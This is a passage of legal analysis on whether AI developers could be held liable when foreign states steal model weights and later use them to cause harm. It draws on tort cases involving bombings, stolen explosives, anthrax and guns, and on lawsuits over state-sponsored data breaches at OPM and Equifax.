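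The Third Circuit relied on *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing that killed 168 people. The victims alleged that ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, which made it harder for ICI to blame the bombers for making its product dangerous. The Tenth Circuit still dismissed their claims. It held that the bombers' conduct was unforeseeable, independent of ICI's and sufficient by itself to cause the injuries.

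To decide what was foreseeable, the court used the test in the official comment on Section 448, which is whether a "recognizable percentage" of people would yield to the temptation the defendant had created. The judges thought too few people could build such a bomb to meet that test. Read literally, the test would help developers, since only a few states can carry out the most sophisticated thefts. But the comment also covers temptations placed where especially vicious people are likely to be. The court saw no reason to expect such people at a farmers' cooperative in Kansas, whereas a leading developer has good reason to expect hostile intelligence services on its network.

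Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the Third Circuit's result but warned that both decisions rested on a "slender and temporal reed", the lack of foreseeability. After two such bombings, the next court might find a third foreseeable.

### Failed security

Claims against companies responsible for security have gone further in court. About seventy injured people and representatives of the dead, along with ten owners of damaged property, sued airlines, airport security companies, the World Trade Center's owners and operators, and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001. Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss their claims in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003).

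The airlines admitted owing a duty to their passengers but not to people on the ground. Their lawyer conceded that an airline would owe one to people on the ground if poor maintenance made a plane crash into a house. He said this case was different because of "the intentional intervening acts of the third party terrorists" and because the liability might be limitless. Hellerstein answered that airport screening protects people on the ground as well as passengers, and that the airlines and the public both expect it to. New York already limited such claims to people who had suffered injury or property damage. Hellerstein saw no principled reason to refuse those claims just because there were so many.

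No terrorist had flown a hijacked airliner into a skyscraper before. But according to LexPlug's *In Re September 11 Litigation*, the court ruled that only the general type of harm had to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Hellerstein stressed that he had not found anyone careless. The families' suits against the airlines then settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines were to blame.

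Victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing sued the Port Authority, and in 2005 a jury put 68% of the fault on the agency and 32% on the terrorists. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2008, according to JURIST's *New York court hears appeal on liability for 1993 World Trade Center* (2011), which also reports the jury's split. Quimbee's *Nash v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* describes a 1984 report by the agency's police superintendent, which warned that terrorists might well attack the center and that its public car parks were vulnerable to a car bomb. The agency's security planners later recommended closing the garage to the public. It stayed open, and in 1993 two men left a bomb there in a rented van.

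New York's highest court overturned this result in 2011. It held that the Port Authority had acted in a "governmental capacity" and was therefore immune, as ASIS International's *Port Authority Immune from Liability for 1993 WTC Bombing* (2012) reports. The ruling protects public bodies that have to decide how to use limited security resources. A private developer could not claim this immunity, though a government laboratory that lost a copy of the weights during safety testing might claim a similar one.

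### Which cases a weight theft resembles

The fertiliser makers sold a useful product and had no control over what buyers did with it. The airlines and the Port Authority controlled the places the attackers had to enter and had taken on the job of screening or guarding them. A developer that stores weights on its own servers is in much the same position as the airlines, because it decides who can reach the weights and does not choose to give the thief anything.

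How specific the warnings were also matters. The fertiliser makers knew that someone might make a bomb from one of the many bags they sold, whereas the Port Authority's police had described the type of attack and the part of the building. Warnings about weight theft fall between the two but are closer to the police warning, because few companies hold the most capable models and RAND has listed the ways a thief might reach them. A warning from a developer's own engineers about an unguarded route would be almost as specific as the police report.

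The developer's best argument for applying the fertiliser cases is that the thief changed the model. If the stolen model could already find serious flaws in software, the thief would need to add little, and the developer could hardly compare it to harmless fertiliser. The comparison would be much stronger if the thief spent two years training an ordinary model to design pathogens. Developers test many of their models for dangerous abilities before release, so their own results may show which case is closer to the facts. However, the Third Circuit's rule on altered products concerned goods that had lawfully left the manufacturer's control, and a court need not extend it to a product that the manufacturer failed to protect from theft.

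### Two crimes, years apart

Harm from stolen weights involves at least two crimes, the theft and the later attack, and the developer could argue that either one ended its responsibility. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model in 2027 and passes it to its own country's army. In 2030 the army uses the model to shut down a city's power supply, and patients on ventilators die.

The developer would struggle to call the theft unforeseeable after warnings such as Anthropic's admission about advanced state hackers. It could respond that no theft of a frontier model's weights has been confirmed, and that the Third Circuit considered what an industry had experienced rather than what it feared. But the software industry has long experience of state hackers stealing valuable files, a category that includes weights. Publishing no warnings would help a developer little, because courts ask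 what a reasonable developer should have expected.

The developer has a better argument about the 2030 attack, because another agency carried it out three years later, after a political decision that had nothing to do with the developer. None of these facts settles the matter by itself. The *Restatement (Second)* treats the passage of time as a factor and sets no fixed limit, and under Section 34 the type of risk matters, not which agency acted. Developers and governments fear theft mainly because of what a thief might do later. If the later attack always excused the developer, the duty to guard weights would cover almost none of the harm that makes guarding them important.

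A developer could still argue that an act of state differs from ordinary crime. In 2013, Hellerstein held that the September 11 attacks were an act of war under CERCLA, the federal law on cleaning up hazardous substances. PropertyCasualty360's *Framing CERCLA'S “Act of War” Defense* (2013) describes the case, brought by the owner of a building one block south of the World Trade Center. CERCLA excuses defendants when an act of war is the only cause of the pollution. The ordinary law of negligence has no such clause, and ten years earlier Hellerstein had allowed claims for deaths and injuries in the same attacks to proceed. Calling a cyberattack an act of war would therefore not be enough to end a negligence case.

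Developers may have more success arguing that they owe no duty at all. New York's courts hesitate to make one party pay for another's crime. They have been more willing when the defendant's relationship with the criminal or the victim puts it in the best position to prevent the harm and limits the number of possible claims. A developer has no relationship with the people a stolen model might hurt, who could be anyone. A judge might also think the government is better placed to stop a foreign intelligence service. But only the developer can restrict access to its own servers, and a duty would require no more than reasonable care.

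Precedents on stolen goods also help victims. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida decision that recognised a duty to guard anthrax against thieves. LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* describes a case in which the court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its stored explosives.

The victims have a much stronger argument than the developer on whether the theft cuts off liability, and probably a slightly stronger one on whether the attack does. Their case would be strongest if the state used an ability that the developer had itself identified as dangerous, in peacetime and soon after the theft. It would be weakest if the state used a heavily modified copy during an open war, while also firing missiles at the same power stations, because a judge would then be most likely to call the attack extraordinary and keep the case from a jury.

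### Sharing the blame with a thief nobody can sue

If the victims win, the jury may have to divide the fault between the developer and the foreign state. The state would usually be immune from suit, so the rules on who pays its share could determine how much the victims recover.

Suppose an attack with a stolen model injures a man. His medical bills and lost wages come to $4 million, and a jury values his pain and suffering at $6 million. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the foreign state.

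| Rule | What the developer pays |
|---|---|
| The developer also pays the criminal's share | $10 million |
| The developer pays all the financial loss, but only its own share for pain and suffering | $5.8 million |
| The developer pays only its own share | $3 million |

The American Law Institute favours making the developer pay the criminal's share in such a case. Under its rules on dividing fault (2000), a defendant who failed to protect somebody from the specific risk of an intentional wrong pays the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Otherwise, a defendant would pay less the worse the crime it should have prevented. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where an unknown gunman had shot a man in a shop's car park, Florida's highest court similarly refused to let the careless defendants reduce what they owed by blaming the gunman.

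California follows the middle rule. New York does too if the defendant's share of the fault is 50% or less, but a defendant with a larger share, such as the Port Authority with 68%, may have to pay all the damages. New York also doesn't count the fault of an absent wrongdoer whom the victim could not bring before the court, which would probably include an immune foreign state.

Arizona generally makes defendants pay only their own share of the damages, but that share can be most of the loss even when someone else committed the crime. In 1998 the state's highest court upheld a verdict that put 75% of the fault for a murder on the city of Phoenix, whose emergency operator had mishandled a call for help, and 25% on the killer. Juries may be more lenient towards a developer whose attacker was a skilled intelligence service.

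The choice of rule could change how much security a developer buys. Under strict liability, the hypothetical developer would buy the extra security only if it had to bear at least 56% of the harm to outsiders, so a 30% share would be too small. A 30% share would be enough under a negligence rule in which juries inferred causation from carelessness, because going without the security would then cost the developer $750 million a year in expected damages.

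A developer that had to pay the thief's share could in principle ask the foreign state to reimburse it, but the state's immunity would usually defeat that claim too.

### The ruling that would settle the question

A US state's highest court would have to settle whether a foreign state's crime cuts off a developer's liability. A trial court's decision would not settle it, and neither would most federal rulings, because negligence is mainly state law and federal courts often have to predict how a state's judges would apply it, as the Third Circuit did in the fertiliser case. A ruling from California's highest court would matter most, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters there, although a court might apply the law of the place where the victims were hurt.

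The question would probably reach that court when a developer tried to have a case dismissed. The judges would assume that the developer had skipped an affordable precaution, that a foreign state had used the gap to copy the weights, and that the foreign state had later injured people with the model. They would decide whether the developer owed those people a duty, and whether a jury could find that the attack was one of the risks that made the poor security careless. If they answered yes to both, victims with similar evidence could take their claims to trial. If they held that a foreign state's attack is always a superseding cause, victims in the court's own state could not recover under negligence or strict liability unless its legislature changed the law.

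## What courts decided about stolen guns, explosives and pathogens

No court has ruled on stolen weights, but the highest courts of several American states have decided whether people who kept explosives, anthrax or guns must pay for what a thief did with them. Some owners had to pay or face a trial, and others owed nothing. The judges' reasons are the best available guide to how a court would treat a developer.

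### Explosives

In the early hours of 7 December 1973, four young men broke into an explosives store outside Anchorage, set a charge and fled. They apparently wanted to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two before. The store held about 80,000 pounds of explosives, and the blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The building owners' insurers and others sued Yukon Equipment, which ran the store, and du Pont, which leased it from the federal government.

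In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies strictly liable. The companies had pointed out that the government had set the land aside for storing explosives, and that the nearest building used for anything else was 3,820 feet away. The court replied that anyone who stores explosives must pay for the damage the explosives cause, wherever they are stored, because that damage is a cost of the business. One judge agreed with the result but would have applied the six factors in the *Restatement (Second)* instead.

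The court also refused to treat the thieves' crime as a superseding cause. In Alaska, a later event ends a defendant's responsibility only if it seems "highly extraordinary" in hindsight that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that intruders had already broken into their explosives stores at least six times. An explosion at the site was also the danger that made storing explosives risky, so the companies could be liable without foreseeing exactly how it would happen.

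A victim of weight theft could use the reasoning about thieves more easily than the rule of strict liability. The Alaskan judges relied on more than a century of decisions about explosives, and accepted that courts may need the six-factor test for "unique hazards". Stored weights are a new hazard, so even an Alaskan court would probably apply the six-factor test, and holding weights would probably not count as abnormally dangerous under it. Some other states are less strict even about explosives. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, applies strict liability to people who use explosives but not to people who store them. Kentucky's highest court made a similar distinction in *Vandiver v. Wilson*, a case about stored dynamite that had exploded.

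Thieves are also likely to use a stolen model somewhere else, whereas the Alaskan explosives went off where the companies kept them. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc* (1981) is a closer match. Thieves took about forty sticks of dynamite from the company's plant in Tyrone, Kentucky. About three weeks after the company reported the theft to federal officials, a bomb exploded at Charles Bridges's home in Indiana, killing his twelve-year-old son and injuring Bridges and another son. The trial judge ruled that even if the company had stored its dynamite carelessly, this was not the legal cause of the family's harm. An appeals court disagreed, but the Indiana Supreme Court reinstated the ruling for the company. According to Casebriefs' *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co*, the Supreme Court also held that courts must decide case by case whether storing dynamite is ultrahazardous,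 the older term for abnormally dangerous.

The *Restatement (Second)* does not settle which court was right. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) explains that someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity remains strictly liable when another person's innocent, negligent or reckless act sets off the harm. The American Law Institute declined to say whether the same is true of intentional acts, which include both stealing weights and attacking people with them.

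English law is clearer and favours the defendant. Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Later judges excused defendants when a stranger had caused the escape. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the Privy Council held that the building's occupier did not have to pay for the goods ruined below. In *Perry v. Kendricks Transport* (1956), a boy threw a lit match that set off petrol fumes in a disused coach. The Court of Appeal added that an owner could still be liable for failing to guard against a stranger's act that he should have expected. A foreign spy would count as a stranger, so English victims of a weight theft would have to prove carelessness.

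### Anthrax

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to addresses in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Boca Raton, inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow, Maureen, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland or from another laboratory it had supplied. She also alleged that samples had been missing from Fort Detrick as early as 1992, and that Battelle had hired people to work with anthrax without checking their backgrounds.

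The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger whom an unknown criminal had killed. A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Florida whether a laboratory that handles ultrahazardous materials must take reasonable care to protect the public from their theft and release. It also asked whether, if not, a history of missing material would create that duty. In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008), the Florida court answered yes to the first question by four votes to one, so it did not need to answer the second.

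The government had argued that poor security was only a failure to act, for which the law seldom imposes liability. The majority disagreed because the laboratories had created the danger by choosing to work with anthrax. It quoted a textbook's example of a train driver who fails to blow the whistle. Courts treat this as driving badly rather than as doing nothing. A developer that trains a dangerous model and then guards it poorly has likewise created the danger it fails to contain. The majority added that the required care grows with the risk, and that people can do almost nothing to protect themselves once anthrax is loose.

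Justice Wells, who dissented, thought the court should have applied the law on ultrahazardous activities instead of negligence. Under that law, he wrote, a laboratory owes a duty only to people it should recognise as likely to be hurt, not to the general public. He suspected that the majority had bent Florida law to suit the federal statute under which Stevens sued the government, because that statute does not permit strict liability claims. Developers would probably repeat his argument that no duty is owed to the general public, because a stolen model could hurt people almost anywhere.

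The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting liability, so no jury decided whether the laboratory had been careless or whether its carelessness had caused the death. The Justice Department had by then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a Fort Detrick scientist who had died in 2008, which would mean that someone the laboratory had trusted with the anthrax took it.

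### Guns

Courts have disagreed more about stolen guns than about anthrax. One night in May 1992, four boys in Billings, Montana, were stealing from parked vehicles when one of them found a pistol under the seat of Thomas Susanj's pickup truck, which was apparently unlocked. Another boy, who was high on marijuana, waved the pistol around and tried to unload it. It went off and killed eleven-year-old Robert Strever, one of the thieves.

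In *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996), the Montana Supreme Court held that gun owners owe the general public a duty to store their guns safely. The court weighed the cost and availability of insurance in recognising this duty, and noted that owners could easily buy liability cover at a reasonable price. An AI developer could not easily buy affordable insurance against catastrophic harm. The court also overruled earlier decisions that had treated a later crime as always ending the first wrongdoer's responsibility. It still found that Susanj, the gun's owner, was not liable, because it thought no reasonable juror could call the whole series of events foreseeable. The boys had stolen from his truck twice, and one had then handled the gun with gross carelessness.

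Maryland's highest court refused to recognise any duty on the part of a gun shop in *Valentine v. On Target, Inc* (1999). Two men stole several handguns from the shop in July 1993, and ten weeks later an unknown person used one of them to murder Joanne Valentine outside her home. Her husband argued that the shop owed everyone in or near the county a duty to keep its guns from thieves. The court replied that nobody owes "a duty to the world at large" to protect it from other people's crimes, and that regulating gun shops was a job for the legislature. It declined to follow the Montana court's view, which it considered too foreign to Maryland law.

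The Maryland decision is narrow. Valentine's husband had not described how the shop displayed its guns or what it should have done differently, and the majority said that a gun shop might be liable on other facts. Three of the seven judges agreed that his complaint lacked enough detail but rejected the view that the shop owed no duty. Maryland courts still apply the general rule, with exceptions where the defendant could control the criminal, had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or had a statutory duty.

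Because states disagree on this, the outcome of a case about stolen weights could depend on which state's law applies. Fort Detrick is in Maryland, but the trial judge in the anthrax case applied Florida law because Stevens had died in Florida, as the Eleventh Circuit explained. Under Maryland's rule, his widow might have lost at the start. If a stolen model injured people in both states, a developer could be liable to some of them and not to others for the same carelessness.

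In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that a homeowner, Sharon Kask, had to face a jury over a shooting with a gun taken from her house. Kask let her boyfriend keep about thirty guns in a locked wooden cabinet in her basement, but anyone with a screwdriver could remove the fitting that held the padlock. The boyfriend's adult son had a key to the house, and Kask knew he had a history of violence and mental illness. He took a handgun from the cabinet and later fatally shot a police officer, Lawrence Jupin.

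The court ruled that Kask owed the officer a duty of reasonable care. She had admitted in testimony that a stolen gun was dangerous in the wrong hands, so the risk was foreseeable and she had in fact foreseen it. Developers have made similar admissions about their models. But the court rejected strict liability, because storing lawfully owned, unloaded guns at home is not ultrahazardous.

Kask also knew the thief and had let him into her house. The court quoted the scholar Andrew McClurg, who found that almost all the decisions in favour of victims of stolen guns involved a thief from the owner's household. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire later used this point to distinguish Kask's case from one in which the murder weapon was a stolen gun. An employee who copies weights fits this pattern better than a foreign hacker does, particularly if managers knew of a reason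 to distrust the employee and didn't revoke access.

### Storage laws and immunity

Some states have passed laws on how to store guns. Massachusetts requires owners to keep them so that only the owner or another licensed user can fire them, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society. In *Long v. Turk*, the Kansas Supreme Court held that the owner of a powerful handgun must take the highest degree of care in guarding it, relying partly on the policy behind two criminal statutes.

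Breaking a safety law can count against an owner, as a breach of California's SB 53 might count against a developer. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver in Washington broke a traffic ordinance by leaving a truck unattended with the key in it, and within two hours a thief had run somebody over. A federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable because the ordinance was meant to protect the public from this kind of harm.

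Legislatures have also protected owners from lawsuits. The year after Strever's case, Montana passed a law under which the owner of stolen property is not liable for harm done with it unless the owner was grossly negligent. The law, in Montana Code Annotated's *Property owner's immunity from damage caused by use of property unlawfully taken* (2025), covers all personal property, not only guns. A developer sued under Montana law could try to use it as a defense. Victims might answer that the developer still has its weights, so nobody has "taken" them. The law does allow claims based on a breach of a safety statute, which is another reason security statutes matter to victims.

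Congress went further for the gun industry in 2005, when the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred most lawsuits against gun makers and licensed dealers over other people's crimes. The main exceptions are for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, and for dealers who supply a gun to somebody they should expect to misuse it. Valentine's husband would probably now lose under this law before a judge considered duty. The act also protects a private owner whose handgun was stolen while a lock or safe made it unusable. Congress could describe that precaution in a sentence, but describing an equivalent one for model weights would be much harder.

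Hyundai and Kia have no such immunity. They sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilisers, the electronic devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia models in 2015, compared with 96% of other makers' models. After online videos showed how to start the cars with a USB cable, thefts soared and some thieves crashed into other people. New York, Seattle and other cities sued the companies, and in November 2023 a federal judge in California allowed the cities' case to proceed. In December 2025 the companies settled with the attorneys general of 35 states, promising free anti-theft hardware for existing cars and immobilisers in future ones. The settlement left open who must pay for a thief's crash, and no jury appears to have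 decided that question by 2026. Immobilisers were cheap and most competitors already used them, and a victim of weight theft would be helped most by showing that the developer lacked precautions of the same kind.

### What seems to decide these cases

The main cases differ in what the thief took, how soon the harm followed and how much warning the owner had:

| Case | Stolen or misused | Time from theft to harm | Warning to the owner | Result |
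|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukon | Explosives | Immediate | At least six break-ins | Strictly liable |
| Stevens | Anthrax | Unknown | Samples allegedly missing since 1992 | Duty owed, then settled |
| Jupin | Handgun | Unknown | Violent man had a key | Duty owed, carelessness left to a jury |
| Strever | Handgun | Same night | No known thefts nearby | Duty owed, but no liability |
| Valentine | Handgun | Ten weeks | None alleged | No duty |

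Whether the defendant had been warned matches the outcomes better than any other factor. The three defendants who lost had each been told, or allegedly been told, of a danger at their own premises, and the two who won had not. Five cases from five states cannot establish a rule, and in the anthrax case the court had only the widow's allegations. But the pattern suggests that general reports about foreign spies may count for less than evidence about a developer's own network. An earlier intrusion would be the closest equivalent to the break-ins in Alaska, and a developer that left the same route open afterwards would have trouble arguing that a later theft was unforeseeable.

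Courts also demand more care with more dangerous things. Anthrax would be a natural comparison for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but not for one that could only write better fraudulent e-mails.

The Maryland judges worried about placing a heavy burden on every gun shop for a public benefit they considered hypothetical. People harmed by stolen weights would probably also have an advantage here, because a ruling about the most capable models would bind only a few companies, all of which know that spies want their weights. That advantage would fade if other developers published equally capable models.

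Model weights are much harder to guard than a pistol. Susanj could have locked his truck, and Kask could have insisted on a better cabinet, but the hypothetical developer's extra security would prevent only one theft in five. Under the reasoning in the anthrax case, a great danger can justify a great expense. However, no judge in these cases had to decide how much an owner must spend on precautions that will probably fail.

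A short gap between the theft and the harm helps plaintiffs less than one might expect. Strever died the same night and his family still lost, while the anthrax case went ahead although nobody knew when the thief had taken the bacteria. A developer would still cite the Kentucky Stone and Valentine cases, where the gaps were three weeks and ten weeks, because an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for years before using it.

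### Where the comparison fails

The owner of a stolen gun or stolen dynamite can discover that it is missing. Kentucky Stone reported its loss before the bomb went off, and Valentine's husband complained that the gun shop had not warned people quickly enough. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice a theft to report. Copying also removes a limit on the damage. The thief in Maryland could pass each handgun to only one person, but a government that steals a model can give it to all of its agencies at once. A judge who already worried about unlimited liability for one stolen handgun would therefore worry more about it for stolen weights.

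Weights also do no physical harm by themselves, unlike explosives and anthrax. In this they resemble the unloaded guns in the Massachusetts case, which is probably the closest precedent on this point and favours negligence over strict liability. The anthrax decision still helps victims because it too rests on negligence, and because the Florida court based its reasoning on the size of the danger and the helplessness of the public, not on how anthrax kills.

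None of these thieves worked for a foreign state. They were teenagers, burglars, a troubled relative and probably a laboratory scientist, and ordinary precautions might have stopped most of them. Even if a court followed the anthrax decision and held that a developer must guard its weights with great care, the victims could still fail to prove that more care would have kept a state out.

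## What lawsuits over state-sponsored data breaches achieved

Foreign states have copied personal records from many organisations, and the people whose records were taken have often sued those organisations. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment* (February 2020), the US attorney general blamed China for breaches at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records, the health insurer Anthem, the credit-reporting agency Equifax and the hotel group Marriott. American officials have also blamed Russia for breaches at Yahoo and the software company SolarWinds, and North Korea for one at the film studio Sony Pictures.

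### What the victims received

The last column of the table divides each settlement or penalty by the number of people affected.

| Breach | State, and who named it | Main ruling | Settlement or penalty | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | China; attorney general | Appeals court revived the employees' suit (2019) | $63 million | $2.85 |
| Anthem | China; attorney general | Trial judge let much of the suit proceed (2016) | $115 million | $1.46 |
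| Equifax | China; attorney general | Trial judge let negligence claims proceed (2019) | $380.5 million | $2.59 |
| Marriott | China; attorney general | Appeals court refused to let guests sue as a group (2025) | $52 million, to states | $0.40 |
| Yahoo | Russia; federal indictment | Trial judge let much of the suit proceed (2017) | $117.5 million | $0.61 |
| Sony Pictures | North Korea; FBI | Trial judge let part of the negligence claim proceed (2015) | About $8 million | About $18 |
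| SolarWinds | Russia; White House | Trial judge dismissed most of a regulator's case (2024) | $26 million, to shareholders | Not applicable |

These sums include lawyers' fees. Marriott's figure is the number of American guest records, and some guests had several. Yahoo's settlement also covered a separate 2013 breach, for which prosecutors did not charge the Russians.

No jury decided whether any of the seven organisations had been careless. Employees and customers of OPM, Anthem, Equifax, Yahoo and Sony sued and then settled. Marriott's guests did worse because members of its loyalty programme had agreed not to bring class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Without a class action, few people will hire a lawyer to recover a few dollars.

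Most of the 22.1 million people affected by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach received nothing from the settlement. Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025) reports that it paid $4.8 million to just over 5,000 people, an average of about $950 each. The remaining $58.2 million in the settlement fund was due to go back to the Treasury. More than 27,000 people applied, but claimants had to prove a financial loss, and less than a fifth of the claims qualified. The government had also signed contracts worth up to $756 million to provide victims with credit monitoring and similar services.

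Equifax's fund offered up to $20,000 for documented losses and could grow by $125 million if claims exceeded it, according to the *Final Order of Approval of Settlement and Certification of Settlement Class* (2020). Lawyers received $77.5 million, according to the law firm Orrick (2021). People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 instead of the monitoring the settlement offered, but only $31 million was set aside for this, enough to pay 248,000 of the 147 million people affected in full. Equifax also agreed to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years, which may have protected people more than the payments did. EPIC's *Federal Court Upholds Settlement Requiring Equifax to Pay for Data Breach* describes a related $575 million settlement with federal agencies and most states, though part of that money went into the same consumer fund.

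### The argument that spies do not steal identities

The lawsuits over the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) are the best test of whether it helps a defendant that the thief was a foreign state. Between November 2013 and November 2014, hackers broke into OPM's network several times and took about 21.5 million background investigation records and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. They got in with login details stolen from KeyPoint, a contractor. OPM's own inspector general had reported serious weaknesses since 2007 and in 2014 advised the agency to shut down the systems that lacked a valid security authorisation, but OPM kept them running.

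Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing: an actual or imminent injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a judgment could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and others feared that the government was listening to their calls with people abroad, and some had spent money to avoid it. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm.

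The government argued that OPM's employees faced no such risk of identity theft. It said that an ordinary criminal steals a Social Security number to open a credit card account, but that the "sophisticated" hackers who attacked OPM probably had other aims. The trial judge noted press and congressional reports that pointed to China, found it implausible that the hackers wanted to steal identities, and dismissed the case.

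In *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019), the D.C. Circuit reversed the trial judge's dismissal by two votes to one. The employees suing had not said who the hackers were, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case may not use her own research against the plaintiffs. The majority added that espionage and identity theft "are not mutually exclusive". Several employees had already found false tax returns or new credit accounts in their names, so the hackers' original motive mattered less. The danger would also last, because nobody can replace a birth date or a fingerprint.

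Judge Stephen Williams dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought espionage was the obvious explanation, and that a government running an expensive operation would hardly bother with "small-potatoes sums". It would also have a strong reason to prevent fraud, because victims who noticed it might change the details that made the files useful. He thought a few frauds among the plaintiffs proved little, since about 3.3% of Americans experience some form of identity theft each year. At that rate, around 700,000 of the 21.5 million people would have been victims each year even without the breach.

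Williams was probably right about how spies behave. The majority answered him largely on procedural grounds, because judges must accept any plausible account the plaintiffs give at the start of a case. The government could have raised the argument again once both sides had gathered evidence, but it settled in 2022 without admitting fault. Orrick (2022) reports that the government was to pay $60 million and the contractor $3 million. The ruling therefore shows that a defendant cannot easily end a case at the outset by blaming spies, but not that the defence would fail at trial.

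The majority also held that the hackers' crime did not excuse OPM if the agency's conduct had created a foreseeable risk of it. The employees sued under the federal Privacy Act, which requires something worse than gross negligence. They met that standard for the time being by alleging that OPM had ignored repeated warnings. However, all three judges rejected a separate claim that the Constitution obliges the government to protect personal data from thieves.

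### Duty and the hackers' crime at Equifax

Equifax was a private company, and its victims relied mainly on claims of ordinary negligence. On 7 March 2017 the makers of software used on its website released a free patch for a serious flaw. Equifax circulated a government warning internally but never installed the patch. Hackers exploited the flaw from 13 May and remained undetected until the end of July.

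In January 2019, Judge Thomas Thrash of the federal court in Atlanta refused to dismiss the negligence claims against Equifax. He held that the company owed people a duty to protect their data because it had allegedly known of a foreseeable risk and failed to take reasonable measures against it. He relied on a case in which a psychiatric hospital gave a weekend pass to a patient who had talked of harming his wife, and the patient killed her and another man. Georgia's highest court had held the hospital responsible under a general duty owed "to all the world" not to create unreasonable risks.

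Equifax cited a more recent Georgia case, *McConnell*, in which a state employee had accidentally e-mailed the personal details of about 4,000 people to 1,000 others. An appeals court had found no duty to safeguard such information. Judge Thrash replied that nobody in that case had ignored a known weakness, and he predicted that Georgia's highest court would not free a credit-reporting agency from all responsibility.

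Four months later, Georgia's highest court upheld the dismissal of *McConnell* and disapproved the phrase about a duty to all the world, which had been one of the main supports for Thrash's ruling. It did not decide whether a company that ignored a known flaw owes a duty. Equifax announced its settlement two months later, so no appeals court reviewed Thrash's reasoning on duty.

Thrash's treatment of the hackers' crime has held up better. In Georgia too, a third party's crime does not excuse a careless defendant that had reasonable grounds to expect it. Equifax allegedly had such grounds, because it knew of breaches at Target, Anthem and Experian, had suffered several itself and had ignored experts' warnings. Equifax also argued that it was not responsible for fraud later committed with the data, because that fraud was a second crime. Thrash rejected this argument too, because Equifax knew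 that other breaches had led to fraud. A developer would make the same two arguments about the theft of its model weights and a later attack that used them.

The indictment of four Chinese officers came in February 2020, seven months after the settlement and a month after Thrash approved it. He issued an amended approval that March, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Equifax Cert Petition*. Justia's *Shiyang Huang v. Equifax Inc* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court upheld everything except extra payments to the people who represented the class. The indictment did not change the outcome, but it came too late to show whether an earlier one would have.

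If the indictment had come in 2018, Equifax could have used the government's argument about spies. Barr said that China could use such data to develop artificial intelligence and choose intelligence targets. The argument might have weakened claims about future fraud, but it would have done much less to excuse Equifax's failure to patch the flaw. Anyone could have exploited the flaw, and installing a free patch was a reasonable precaution whoever the hackers were.

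### Standing after TransUnion

The Supreme Court made breach suits harder to bring in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, another credit-reporting agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent businesses the reports of only 1,853 of them during the period at issue. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages over the false label, because a risk of future harm isn't enough by itself.

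The Equifax class avoided this problem because the appeals court ruled on its case three weeks before *TransUnion*. The same court had already held in another case that a higher risk of identity theft was not enough to sue, according to Balch & Bingham (2021), a law firm, which suggests that the court accepted the Equifax class because the stolen data was so extensive. Two years after *TransUnion*, the court allowed a claim against a restaurant company, Brinker, based on the risk of future harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Steinmetz v. Brinker International, Inc* summarises the ruling as covering data that thieves had put on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade.

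Because of that distinction, a state's involvement matters more than it did in 2019. When a criminal offers stolen data for sale, the offer is evidence that helps victims establish standing, but an intelligence service that keeps the data to itself creates no such evidence, so its victims may be unable to sue even if the defendant's security was just as poor. People who have already lost money still have standing. Those who reasonably paid for credit monitoring might too, though courts differ on this.

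### Proving that this breach caused the loss

A fraud victim must still connect the fraud to the defendant's breach. Equifax pointed out that more than 1,500 other breaches had occurred in 2017. Judge Thrash answered that if this were a defence, enough breaches would mean that "individual companies will never be found liable". The appeals court in the OPM case adopted the same reasoning.

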